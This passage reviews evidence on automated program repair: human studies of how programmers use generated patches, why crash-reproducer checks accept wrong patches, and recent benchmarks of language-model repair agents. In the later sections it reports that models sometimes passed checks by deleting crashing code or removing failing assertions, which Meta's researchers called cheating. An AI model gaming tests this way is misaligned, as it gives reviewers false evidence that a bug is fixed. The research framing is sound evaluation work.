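GenProg's developers at first expected programmers to read a patch before installing it. Le Goues and colleagues recalled in 2025 that, in the work leading up to GenProg, they planned to attach candidate patches to bug reports, where even a wrong patch might save a programmer time by suggesting an idea. Weak tests matter much less if programmers reliably notice when a patch is wrong.

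### How easy the patches were to understand

The first large study with human participants, *A Human Study of Patch Maintainability* (Fry, Landau and Weimer, 2012), tested how easily people could understand patched code, since programmers have to work with a patch long after it is applied.

The study used 32 bugs from GenProg's benchmark and 18 GenProg patches. The researchers recruited 41 students and 116 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and kept the 102 who answered accurately enough. Each participant read 23 extracts of C code, each 50 lines long. Some came from the faulty programs and others from versions that GenProg or human programmers had patched. For each extract, participants answered a question that comes up in maintenance, such as what value a variable has at a certain line, without running the code.

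Another tool had written comments for some of the GenProg patches, describing the change in the form "if X, do Y instead of Z". The human-written patches came with their programmers' own notes, if there were any.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the kinds of patch (p = 0.066), but speed did. Compared with the faulty original, people took 20.9 percent longer to reach a correct answer with human patches that had lasted, and 10.6 percent less time with commented GenProg patches. Fry and colleagues add the two figures and report a saving of 31.5 percent (p < 0.048). As a share of the time taken with the human patches, the saving is about 26 percent. Without the comments, GenProg's patches were slightly less maintainable than human ones. The researchers did not add the same kind of comment to the human patches, so the comments may account for the whole advantage.

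In their 2015 audit, Qi and colleagues argued that the result is less surprising given that most GenProg patches amount to a single deletion, which leaves less code to understand. They also found no sign that any participant had noticed the patches were wrong, and they questioned the point of measuring how well people understand patches that don't work.

Fry and colleagues had deliberately not evaluated correctness, reasoning that earlier work had done so and that every patch passed all the available tests. The audit undermines both reasons. Fifteen of the 18 GenProg patches were for PHP and libtiff, the two programs with faulty test scripts. If each patch was for a different bug, at least seven of the 18 did not pass their own tests, and at most two were correct.

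In the paper's opening example, a PHP function that compares parts of two strings sometimes stopped too early, and the human fix removed the check responsible. GenProg instead changed a function that trims unwanted characters, such as spaces, from the end of a string. The original loop shortened the string by one for each character it should trim. GenProg's version always shortens it by exactly one, so "abc" loses its "c", and a string that ends in three spaces keeps two. The patch may have passed the tests only because GenProg's harness ran PHP's test script with the patched copy of PHP.

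Fry and colleagues described GenProg's patch and the human patch as functionally equivalent. Participants were 6.05 percent more accurate on GenProg's version than on the original code, and 0.25 percent less accurate on the human version. People can evidently work out what a patch does without realizing that it is incorrect.

This doesn't show that reviewers would miss such a patch, because nobody asked the participants to look for mistakes. But participants' confidence in their answers barely correlated with whether the answers were right (0.18), so a reviewer's feeling of having understood a patch may be unreliable.

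### Good and bad patches as debugging aids

In *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (2014), Tao, Kim and colleagues asked 95 people to fix bugs with a generated patch as an aid. The participants were 44 graduate students, 28 software engineers and 23 Mechanical Turk workers. The five bugs came from real Java software, and each had two patches from GenProg and PAR. In an earlier survey, 85 developers and students had ranked these patches by how acceptable they looked. Tao and colleagues called the preferred patch for each bug "high-quality" and the other "low-quality".

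A control group received only the name of the faulty method. The researchers warned the other participants that the patches might not fix the bugs. They counted a participant's fix as correct if it passed the tests and had the same meaning as the developers' fix.

| Aid | Fixes submitted | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the faulty method | 109 | 52 (48%) | 17.3 minutes |
| High-quality patch | 116 | 82 (71%) | 14.7 minutes |
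| Low-quality patch | 112 | 37 (33%) | 16.3 minutes |

High-quality patches multiplied the odds of a correct fix by 3.5, after adjusting for the bug and the participant's background. The harm from low-quality patches was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.09), and neither kind of patch significantly affected how long participants took. High-quality patches helped most with the hardest bug, where 70 percent of the participants given one produced a correct fix and none of the others did.

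One low-quality patch deleted the whole body of a loop. Participants who saw it did no worse than the control group, and Tao and colleagues suggest it looked too simple to trust. One participant complained that a low-quality patch seemed just to delete the block of code. Crude deletions may therefore be among the easier wrong patches to spot, but this evidence comes from a single bug.

The study's main weakness is that its labels record which patch people preferred, not which was correct. One of the ten patches, as printed in the paper, replaces the condition `fa * fb >= 0.0` with `fa * fb > 0.0 || fa * fb >= 0.0`. The two conditions are equivalent, so that patch cannot have fixed anything.

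Programmers may also struggle to choose among several patches. In *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019) told two groups of developers which line of a C program was faulty. They also gave one group five patches for that line, which all passed the tests although only one was correct. To the researchers' surprise, that group did not produce more correct fixes. When Long and Rinard estimated how many bugs a programmer could fix by reading up to ten of Prophet's patches, they assumed that the programmer would recognise the correct one, which this experiment suggests was optimistic.

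### Wrong suggestions that pass every test

The best evidence on plausible but incorrect patches comes from *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?* (Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun, 2024). The study recruited 40 computer science students with a median of six years' programming experience. Each student had about 30 minutes for each of four bugs, drawn from a set of nine in Defects4J. Students received no suggestion for one bug, and for the others they received the developers' fix, a correct patch from a repair tool, or an overfitting patch from one. The tools were SimFix, TBar (which fills in repair templates), and Recoder (a neural network trained on past fixes).

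Every suggestion passed all the project's tests. The students did not know where a suggestion came from or whether it was right, but the researchers had told them that a patch could pass the tests without fixing the bug. The researchers judged the students' fixes using both hidden tests and inspection.

| Suggestion | Correct fix | Overfitting fix | Fix that failed a test | No fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
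| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Overfitting patch | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct patch from a tool | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Developers' fix | 39 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

(The last two rows add up to more than 40 because, for one bug, the tool's patch was identical to the developers' fix, and the researchers counted those nine sessions in both rows.)

Of the 40 students who received an overfitting patch, 27 submitted an overfitting fix. Students rated these patches lower than correct ones, so they had some sense of the difference, but most did not act on it. More experienced students were no better at recognising overfitting patches.

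Eladawy and colleagues report that 38 percent of students produced a correct fix without help, compared with 98 percent of those given a correct patch from a tool and 20 percent of those given an overfitting one. A correct patch from a tool multiplied the odds of a correct fix by about 140, while an overfitting one cut them by 65 percent, though the second effect was only weakly significant (p = 0.081). The first figure is so large because odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and almost everyone with a correct patch succeeded.

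In their retrospective, Le Goues and colleagues summarise the study by writing that overfitting suggestions hurt less than good ones help. That is true of one suggestion compared with another, but a tool's overall effect depends on how many of its suggestions are correct, as Eladawy and colleagues point out. Combining the rates in the table gives a rough idea of that effect:

| Share of suggestions that are correct | Correct fixes | Overfitting fixes |
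|---|---|---|
| No suggestions given | 38% | 15% |
| 11% | 29% | 60% |
| 50% | 59% | 34% |
| 78% | 81% | 15% |

The 11 percent row matches GenProg's record on the C benchmark (2 of 18 bugs). At that rate, programmers would do better with no suggestions. Suggestions increase the number of correct fixes once about 23 percent of them are right, but they also add overfitting fixes until about 78 percent are right. These thresholds are only illustrative, since they come from students fixing nine fairly simple bugs in unfamiliar code.

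Much of the harm came from students who might otherwise have submitted nothing. Without a suggestion, 15 of the 40 attempts ended with no fix, compared with 3 when the suggestion was an overfitting patch. An overfitting fix hides whatever is still wrong by making the test pass, whereas the test would keep failing if the bug were left unfixed.

The students liked the suggestions anyway. On average, they rated their likelihood of using such a tool in future at 9 out of 10.

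### SapFix at Facebook

Professional engineers reviewing code they know might do better than students. At Facebook, the tool Sapienz automatically tests the company's Android apps, and SapFix proposes fixes for crashes that Sapienz finds. When Facebook announced SapFix, it said that an engineer always decides whether to deploy a fix, and that engineers had already accepted some fixes and put them into production.

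According to Eladawy and colleagues, Facebook's developers judged 48 percent of SapFix's patches correct and edited half of those by hand. They therefore considered only about a quarter of the patches both correct and good enough to use as written. If their judgement is accurate, SapFix did much better than GenProg, but engineers still had to catch roughly one bad patch for every good one.

It is also hard to tell how much the patches themselves contributed. Eladawy and colleagues suggest that Facebook's repair tools may speed up fixes partly by drawing attention to particular bugs. Facebook's announcement gives this idea some support, since developers fixed about three-quarters of the problems Sapienz reported when SapFix was not yet running at the same scale.

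### Bloomberg's trial

Bloomberg, the financial data company, built a prototype called Fixie for an easier task, repairing small bugs that engineers kept fixing by hand in much the same way (Kirbas, Windels and colleagues, 2021, *On the Introduction of Automatic Program Repair in Bloomberg*). Some of its fixes came from existing code-checking tools, engineers wrote others, and Fixie learned the rest from past changes. Most of the learned fixes dealt with error codes or warnings from code checkers, not crashes. Each fix had to pass Bloomberg's automatic checks, and then at least one engineer had to review it.

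Engineers accepted 61 of 127 fixes (48 percent) while Bloomberg was moving its software to a new build system. This figure measures how often they accepted a routine change that they would otherwise have made by hand. SapFix's figure is also 48 percent but measures something different.

Engineers sometimes rejected fixes that worked as intended. One type of fix rewrote loops in a newer style of C++, and some engineers turned it down because their older compilers did not support that style. Early in the trial, others had objected to suggestions that came "out of the blue" and seemed distracting or a waste of time. Kirbas and colleagues don't say how many of the 66 unaccepted fixes were wrong.

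Whether programmers accept a fix seems to depend heavily on its timing and presentation, as well as its correctness. *User-Centric Deployment of Automated Program Repair at Bloomberg* (2023) reports acceptance rates as high as 74.56 percent for B-Assist, a later Bloomberg tool. B-Assist sends each suggestion to the engineers who know the affected code best, when it is relevant to them. Better fixes may also have contributed to the higher rate.

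*Towards Developer-Centered Automatic Program Repair* (Winter, Nowack and colleagues, 2022) reports similar views from focus groups with 17 Bloomberg staff. Engineers were happy to treat a fix as a starting point and did not need it to be fully accurate. One of Fixie's developers thought that how and when a fix appears may matter even more than whether it is correct.

An engineer's acceptance is better evidence than a passing test, because the engineer may know what the code is meant to do. But the engineer judges the patch only when accepting it, and Kirbas and colleagues do not report how many of the 61 accepted fixes later caused trouble. Fry and colleagues cite a study of operating systems in which 15 to 24 percent of programmers' own fixes for bugs found after release were wrong and affected users.

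Reviewers may also rely on the same tests that the repair tool used. Another of Fixie's developers told Winter and colleagues that engineers need concrete evidence that a fix is good, and suggested showing them that a failing test now passes. The developer said this would be "direct proof that this is actually solving something". All 40 of the overfitting patches that Eladawy and colleagues handed out would also have made a failing test pass.

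## What these findings predict for patches judged by a crash reproducer

Programmers often learn of a security bug from a single input that crashes the program, with no record of what the program should have done instead. A repair tool can then check little more than whether the crash still happens. Zhang, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2023), in *Program Repair by Fuzzing over Patch and Input Space*, call freedom from crashes a "weak oracle" and point out that overfitting is especially hard to avoid here because the exploit is the only failing test.

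### What the older studies did and did not claim

Qi and colleagues had already warned about both weak proxies and deletion, but the weak proxies they found mostly checked exit codes. They did not run an experiment in which a tool only had to stop a crash.

In his 2013 keynote, Weimer said researchers could already generate inputs that run most of a program but often judged the results by a single rule: "if it crashes on that input, that's bad". He proposed work on oracles that describe at least part of the correct behaviour. He did not predict which wrong patches the crash rule would accept, so the predictions below are inferences from the older results.

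### Why a crash check accepts more wrong patches

On the same inputs, every patch that passes a check for the right output also passes a check that the program doesn't crash, because a run that crashes has not produced the right output. Some patches pass only the crash check, such as a version of `mean` that returns 99 for an empty list.

Correct patches pass both checks, so switching to the crash check adds only wrong ones:

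share correct under the crash check = C ÷ (P + E)

C is the number of correct patches, P is the number that pass the output check, and E is the number that avoid the crash but give a wrong output. Since E can't be negative, the share of correct patches under the crash check can't be higher than C ÷ P, the share under the output check. In the earlier made-up case, 2 of 40 passing patches were correct, or 5 percent. If another 60 pass only the crash check, the share falls to 2 percent.

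E is rarely zero, because making the program quit before it reads the input stops almost any crash. Kali, whose patched programs had to produce correct output, found a passing deletion for only 27 of 105 C bugs. If the only requirement is to stop a crash, some deletion will always pass. Of the three programs in Weimer's test questions, a crash reproducer reliably rejects only the one that always crashes. An empty program passes, and so does an infinite loop unless the test has a time limit.

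The argument depends on the output check counting a crash as a failure, which GenProg's PHP harness did not do, and accepting every correct patch. It also depends on both checks using the same inputs, which they seldom do in practice. A crash check needs no known answers, so it can run on thousands of inputs and reject a patch that passes three output tests. Zhang, Shariffdeen and colleagues used this in FuzzRepair, which alternates between generating patches and generating inputs, and drops patches that make the program crash or hang. They report that it repaired security holes better than GenProg, Prophet and Fix2Fit did.

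The formula also describes a tool that chooses blindly among the patches that pass. A programmer, or a tool that usually writes sensible code, may do much better. For them, the weak check matters mainly because it doesn't catch their incorrect patches.

### Three predictions and a worked example

The earlier findings suggest three things about patches judged by a reproducer:

1. A patch that removes the crashing feature will pass.
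2. A few extra regression tests will reject that patch only if they use the feature. GenProg's nullhttpd patch passed because no test sent a POST request.
3. Fuzzing will catch a patch that deletes a guard, because bad data then reaches code that can't handle it. It will miss a patch that deletes behaviour, because code that never runs can't crash. GenProg's patched PHP had no new failures on 100,000 random requests, and Opad missed 10 of Kali's 17 wrong patches.

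A small parser shows how these differ. Suppose a program reads messages that contain a title. The first byte gives the length of the title, then comes the title itself, and then a zero byte. This function prints the title and returns 0, or returns -1 if the message is malformed:

```c
1   int print_title(const char *msg, size_t size) {
2       size_t len = (unsigned char) msg[0];
3       if (msg[len + 1] != 0) return -1;
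4       puts(msg + 1);
5       return 0;
6   }
```

The message has `size` bytes, always at least one. Line 3 is a guard that checks for a zero byte at the end of the title, using the length given in the message to find that position. But the function doesn't check that the length fits within the message. The reproducer is a four-byte message containing a length of 9, followed by "Hi" and a zero byte. Line 3 therefore reads well past the end of the message, and the sanitizer stops the program.

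Here are four patches that prevent this:

- The correct bound inserts `if (len + 1 >= size) return -1;` before line 3.
- The early return inserts `return 0;` at the top of the function.
- The removed call deletes the program's only call to `print_title`.
- The removed guard deletes line 3. The function then goes straight to `puts`, which prints "Hi" and stops at the zero byte.

The table compares them on four checks. The regression suite tests the rest of the program but never uses a title. The output test sends a valid message with the title "Hi" and checks that the program prints it.

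| Patch | Reproducer | Fuzzing with a sanitizer | Regression suite without titles | Output test of a title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct bound | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Early return | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Removed call | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Removed guard | pass | fail | pass | pass |

A fuzzer should soon try a message with no zero byte, such as a length of 2 followed by "Hi!". The original function rejects this message at line 3. Without the guard, `puts` reads past the end of the message, and the sanitizer reports an error. The fuzzer can't catch the early return or the removed call, because with either patch the program no longer reads titles. Only the output test catches those two, and it misses the removed guard because a valid title still prints. The regression suite catches none of the three wrong patches, however many tests it has, so a tool needs both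 fuzzing and a test of the feature to reject them all.

Checking the function's return value on the reproducer would also help. It should be -1, and none of the three wrong patches returns that. However, a patch that adds an early `return -1;` would pass this check while rejecting every valid title, so a test with a valid title is still necessary.

### When survival is the goal

ClearView is the best evidence that patches judged by crashes can be good. Its developers wanted programs to survive attacks, and they tested it on Firefox with a red team, an outside group that plays the attacker. It stopped nine of the ten attacks, at least four of them with a correct patch. Weimer lists 57 tests for the trial, which were ordinary web pages that Firefox still displayed properly after patching.

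ClearView's patches probably did less damage than GenProg's because they take effect only when a normally true condition is violated. In the title example, a tool like this might infer that the length always fits inside the message. A patch that enforced this condition would not affect valid titles, whereas the early return affects every title. The 57 pages also test features the attacks did not involve, although so few pages can cover only a small part of what a browser does.

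Other tools built to keep programs running after errors have sometimes produced fully correct behaviour. Qi and colleagues cite RCV, which helps programs recover from division by zero and null-pointer dereferences. For most of the 18 security bugs in its evaluation, a program that recovered with RCV behaved identically to the developers' fixed version. In `mean`, for instance, skipping the division only when the divisor is zero is a correct fix.

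A patch that prevents a crash is often useful even when the program then gives a wrong result. When a browser crashes, the user loses every open page, which is much worse than losing one page's title. Some memory errors also let an attacker take control of the machine, so blocking the attack may matter more than anything the patch breaks. But in a program that calculates drug doses, a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

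A reproducer therefore tests roughly the right thing for an emergency defence, though only for one version of the attack. But a program patched with the early return or the removed call would also survive the attack on the title parser, so anyone who wants the feature to keep working has to test the feature separately.

### What happened when researchers checked newer patches again

Newer repair tools use language models, which write patches as programmers do instead of trying small edits at random. Researchers have run stricter checks on patches from these tools that had already passed a reproducer.

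Meta (2025) released AutoPatchBench, a set of 136 C and C++ vulnerabilities found by fuzzers. In a trial on 113 of the simpler ones, each language model was given the functions involved in the crash and rewrote one of them. If the program didn't compile or still crashed, the model tried again. The models stopped the crash in about 60 percent of cases. Meta then fuzzed each patched program for ten minutes and compared its internal state with that of the developers' fixed version. Only 5 to 11 percent of the cases passed all of these checks.

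That last comparison could be too strict, since two good fixes may leave a program in different states. Meta therefore asked security experts to read 44 patches from one model, Llama 4 Maverick, that had passed the fuzzing, and they accepted 5. The comparison had also accepted those 5, so it had not rejected any good patches in this sample, but it had accepted 7 bad ones. The tool was deliberately basic and models have improved much since, so the low success rate is out of date. The trial still shows how many wrong patches can pass a reproducer and a short round of fuzzing.

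The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, used stricter rules. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help, finding and patching vulnerabilities in C and Java programs. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a patch earned 3 to 6 points and a crashing input 1 or 2. The organisers tested each patch on the crashing inputs found by any of the teams, and the patch also had to preserve the program's functionality. They then checked patches by hand after the competition, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), so stopping the crash and passing the functional tests was not enough.

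Mistakes carried a fairly small penalty, however. A team with 50 percent accuracy on a challenge lost only 6 percent of its points there. Two of the seven systems had patch accuracy below a third, mostly because they submitted bursts of invalid patches on one or two challenges.

Zhang, Park and colleagues also ran two general patching agents on the final's 63 planted vulnerabilities: Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a simple agent from the winning team's system. Both agents received the crashing inputs and sanitizer reports. Two experts then read the patches that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the functional tests, and rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57.

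The best finalists did better in the same study, with 16 to 21 percent of their patches wrong. According to the winning team's own report, *ATLANTIS* (2025), the team submitted patches that had passed its internal tests for 42 vulnerabilities, and the organisers gave credit for 31. They did not explain why they withheld credit for the other 11 (26 percent), so some may have failed for reasons other than wrong behaviour.

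In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) judged many more patches without reading them, by using tests that developers had written. When programmers fix a crash, they often turn the reproducer into a test that checks what the program should do with that input. The researchers collected 209 vulnerabilities with such tests from 20 C and C++ projects. They ran three repair tools, each with two language models, and made five attempts per vulnerability with each combination. Of the 2,952 patches that stopped the crash and passed the project's existing tests, 1,250 failed the developers' new tests.

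These new tests can fail a patch that handles the bad input in a reasonable but different way from the developers' version. They also let some wrong patches through. The researchers read all 1,702 patches that passed and found that 172 had bypassed a safety check instead of fixing the bug. Together with the 1,250 that failed, this makes 48 percent of the original 2,952 patches wrong.

The most recent and most detailed of these studies, *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested 11 agents on 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. It used only bugs that the developers had fixed outside the functions listed in the crash report, so that an agent couldn't find the right place just by reading the report. It also moved each bug into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code, because a language model might otherwise remember the published fix. On an older benchmark,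 about a quarter of the patches from three agents closely resembled the developers' own.

The researchers fuzzed the faulty programs to collect harmless inputs and other inputs that triggered the same bug. A task counted as solved only if its patch stopped all the related crashes, caused no sanitizer errors on the harmless inputs, gave the same output on them as a carefully checked reference fix, and passed the project's unit tests.

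| Agent | Stopped the reproducer | Stopped related crashes too | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, the AI Cyber Challenge winner | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

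Judging patches with a reproducer can even rank tools in the wrong order, as the last two agents in the table show. GPT-5 stopped far more crashes than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks. Giving Codex five times the budget raised the share of tasks it solved only from 59.2 to 61.5 percent.

The next table gives the share of passing patches that turned out to be wrong in each study, or that failed a stricter check:

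| Study and tool | What the patches had passed | Stricter check | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | Reproducer, ten minutes of fuzzing | Experts | 39 of 44 (89%) |
| Zhang, Park and colleagues, Claude Code | Reproducer, functional tests | Experts | 20 of 53 (38%) |
| Zhang, Park and colleagues, MultiRetrieval | Reproducer, functional tests | Experts | 26 of 57 (46%) |
| Yu, Shi and colleagues, three tools | Reproducer, existing tests | Developers' new tests | 1,250 of 2,952 (42%) |
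| Shen and colleagues, Codex | Reproducer | Related crashes, outputs, unit tests | 81 of 207 (39%) |

Four of the five rates are close to 40 percent, but this is partly a coincidence, because the studies used different bugs, tools and standards. Shen and colleagues also deliberately chose bugs that are easy to patch in the wrong place. These rates are far better than GenProg's on the C benchmark, where 105 of 110 plausible patches were wrong. The newer tools write much better patches, but the reproducer still doesn't show which ones are correct.

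### How the predictions did

PatchBench gives the clearest support for the basic argument because Shen and colleagues ran a crash check and an output check on the same harmless inputs. Codex passed the crash check on 98.1 percent of tasks but the output check on only 80.3 percent, so the crash check missed most of the damage, as the argument predicts. The researchers also read the 18 Codex patches that failed only the output check and found all of them wrong, which means that in these cases the output check was catching real mistakes rather than harmless differences from the reference fix.

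The prediction about deletion was only partly correct. Several of the studies found patches that passed the reproducer by removing the crashing code. Meta's researchers called this cheating and noticed it more often when a model kept retrying after a failed attempt, which makes sense because each retry gives the model another chance to find a change that merely stops the crash. Most of the 172 patches that bypassed a safety check in the study by Yu, Shi and colleagues are presumably deletions too, since removing a failing assertion was one of the two main methods the study describes.

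But deletion is no longer the usual mistake. None of these studies reports what share of wrong patches simply delete a feature, so it isn't possible to make a direct comparison with GenProg, where 99 of 105 wrong patches amounted to a single deletion. The other categories are clearly larger, though. Yu, Shi and colleagues sorted their 1,250 failures into three groups:

| Type of error | Patches |
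|---|---|
| Right place, but breaks the program's specification | 680 (54%) |
| Wrong place, so the underlying cause remains | 515 (41%) |
| Poor coding practice | 55 (4%) |

Many patches in the first group turn a crash into an error message when the program should have accepted the input. This is similar to deletion but milder, because the program loses the ability to handle some inputs while the rest of the feature still works.

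The evidence on regression tests mostly fits the second prediction. The patches that Yu, Shi and colleagues studied had passed large test suites, including about 18,700 tests for PHP and 48,600 for the standard version of Python, but one new test aimed at the right behaviour often exposed a mistake. Zhang, Park and colleagues also found patches that changed a program's behaviour in ways its functional tests did not cover.

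General test suites can still catch bad patches. In PatchBench, Codex stopped the reproducer on nearly all tasks but failed the unit tests on about 10 percent of them. Nobody measured whether the tests that caught these patches used the repaired feature, so it remains an inference that tests help only when they use it. A test that doesn't use the feature would probably fail only if the patch also damaged something else.

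The third prediction held up well for patches that delete or alter behaviour. Meta's experts rejected 39 of 44 patches that had survived fuzzing, and the harmless inputs in PatchBench seldom produced new crashes. The prediction that fuzzing catches deleted guards remains untested here, because none of these studies counts such patches separately. The evidence for it still comes from older tools such as Opad, which rejected patches that removed libtiff's overflow check.

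The predictions left out the most common mistake in PatchBench, where agents add a check near the crash that blocks the reproducer but leaves other routes to the same bug open. This mistake accounts for 41 of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the reproducer but failed later, and for a similar share of those from two other agents. In the title parser, the crudest version would be `if (len == 9) return -1;`, which blocks the reproducer but not a message with a false length of 10.

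Incomplete fixes like this were already a known problem, which Fix2Fit tried to address. Older tools that mainly deleted code had fewer chances to make this mistake, because removing the code that reads titles also removes any errors in handling their length. A language model trained on many bounds checks is more likely than those tools to add one in the wrong place.

Fuzzing is much better at catching these patches than at catching lost features, because the original crash comes back. Codex stopped the reproducer from crashing the program on 207 tasks, but on 33 of them a related input still caused a crash. The type of fuzzer made a large difference. Shen and colleagues ran two fuzzers for ten minutes each. The one that started from the reproducer and stayed close to its path through the program found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability, compared with 4 for the ordinary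 fuzzer.
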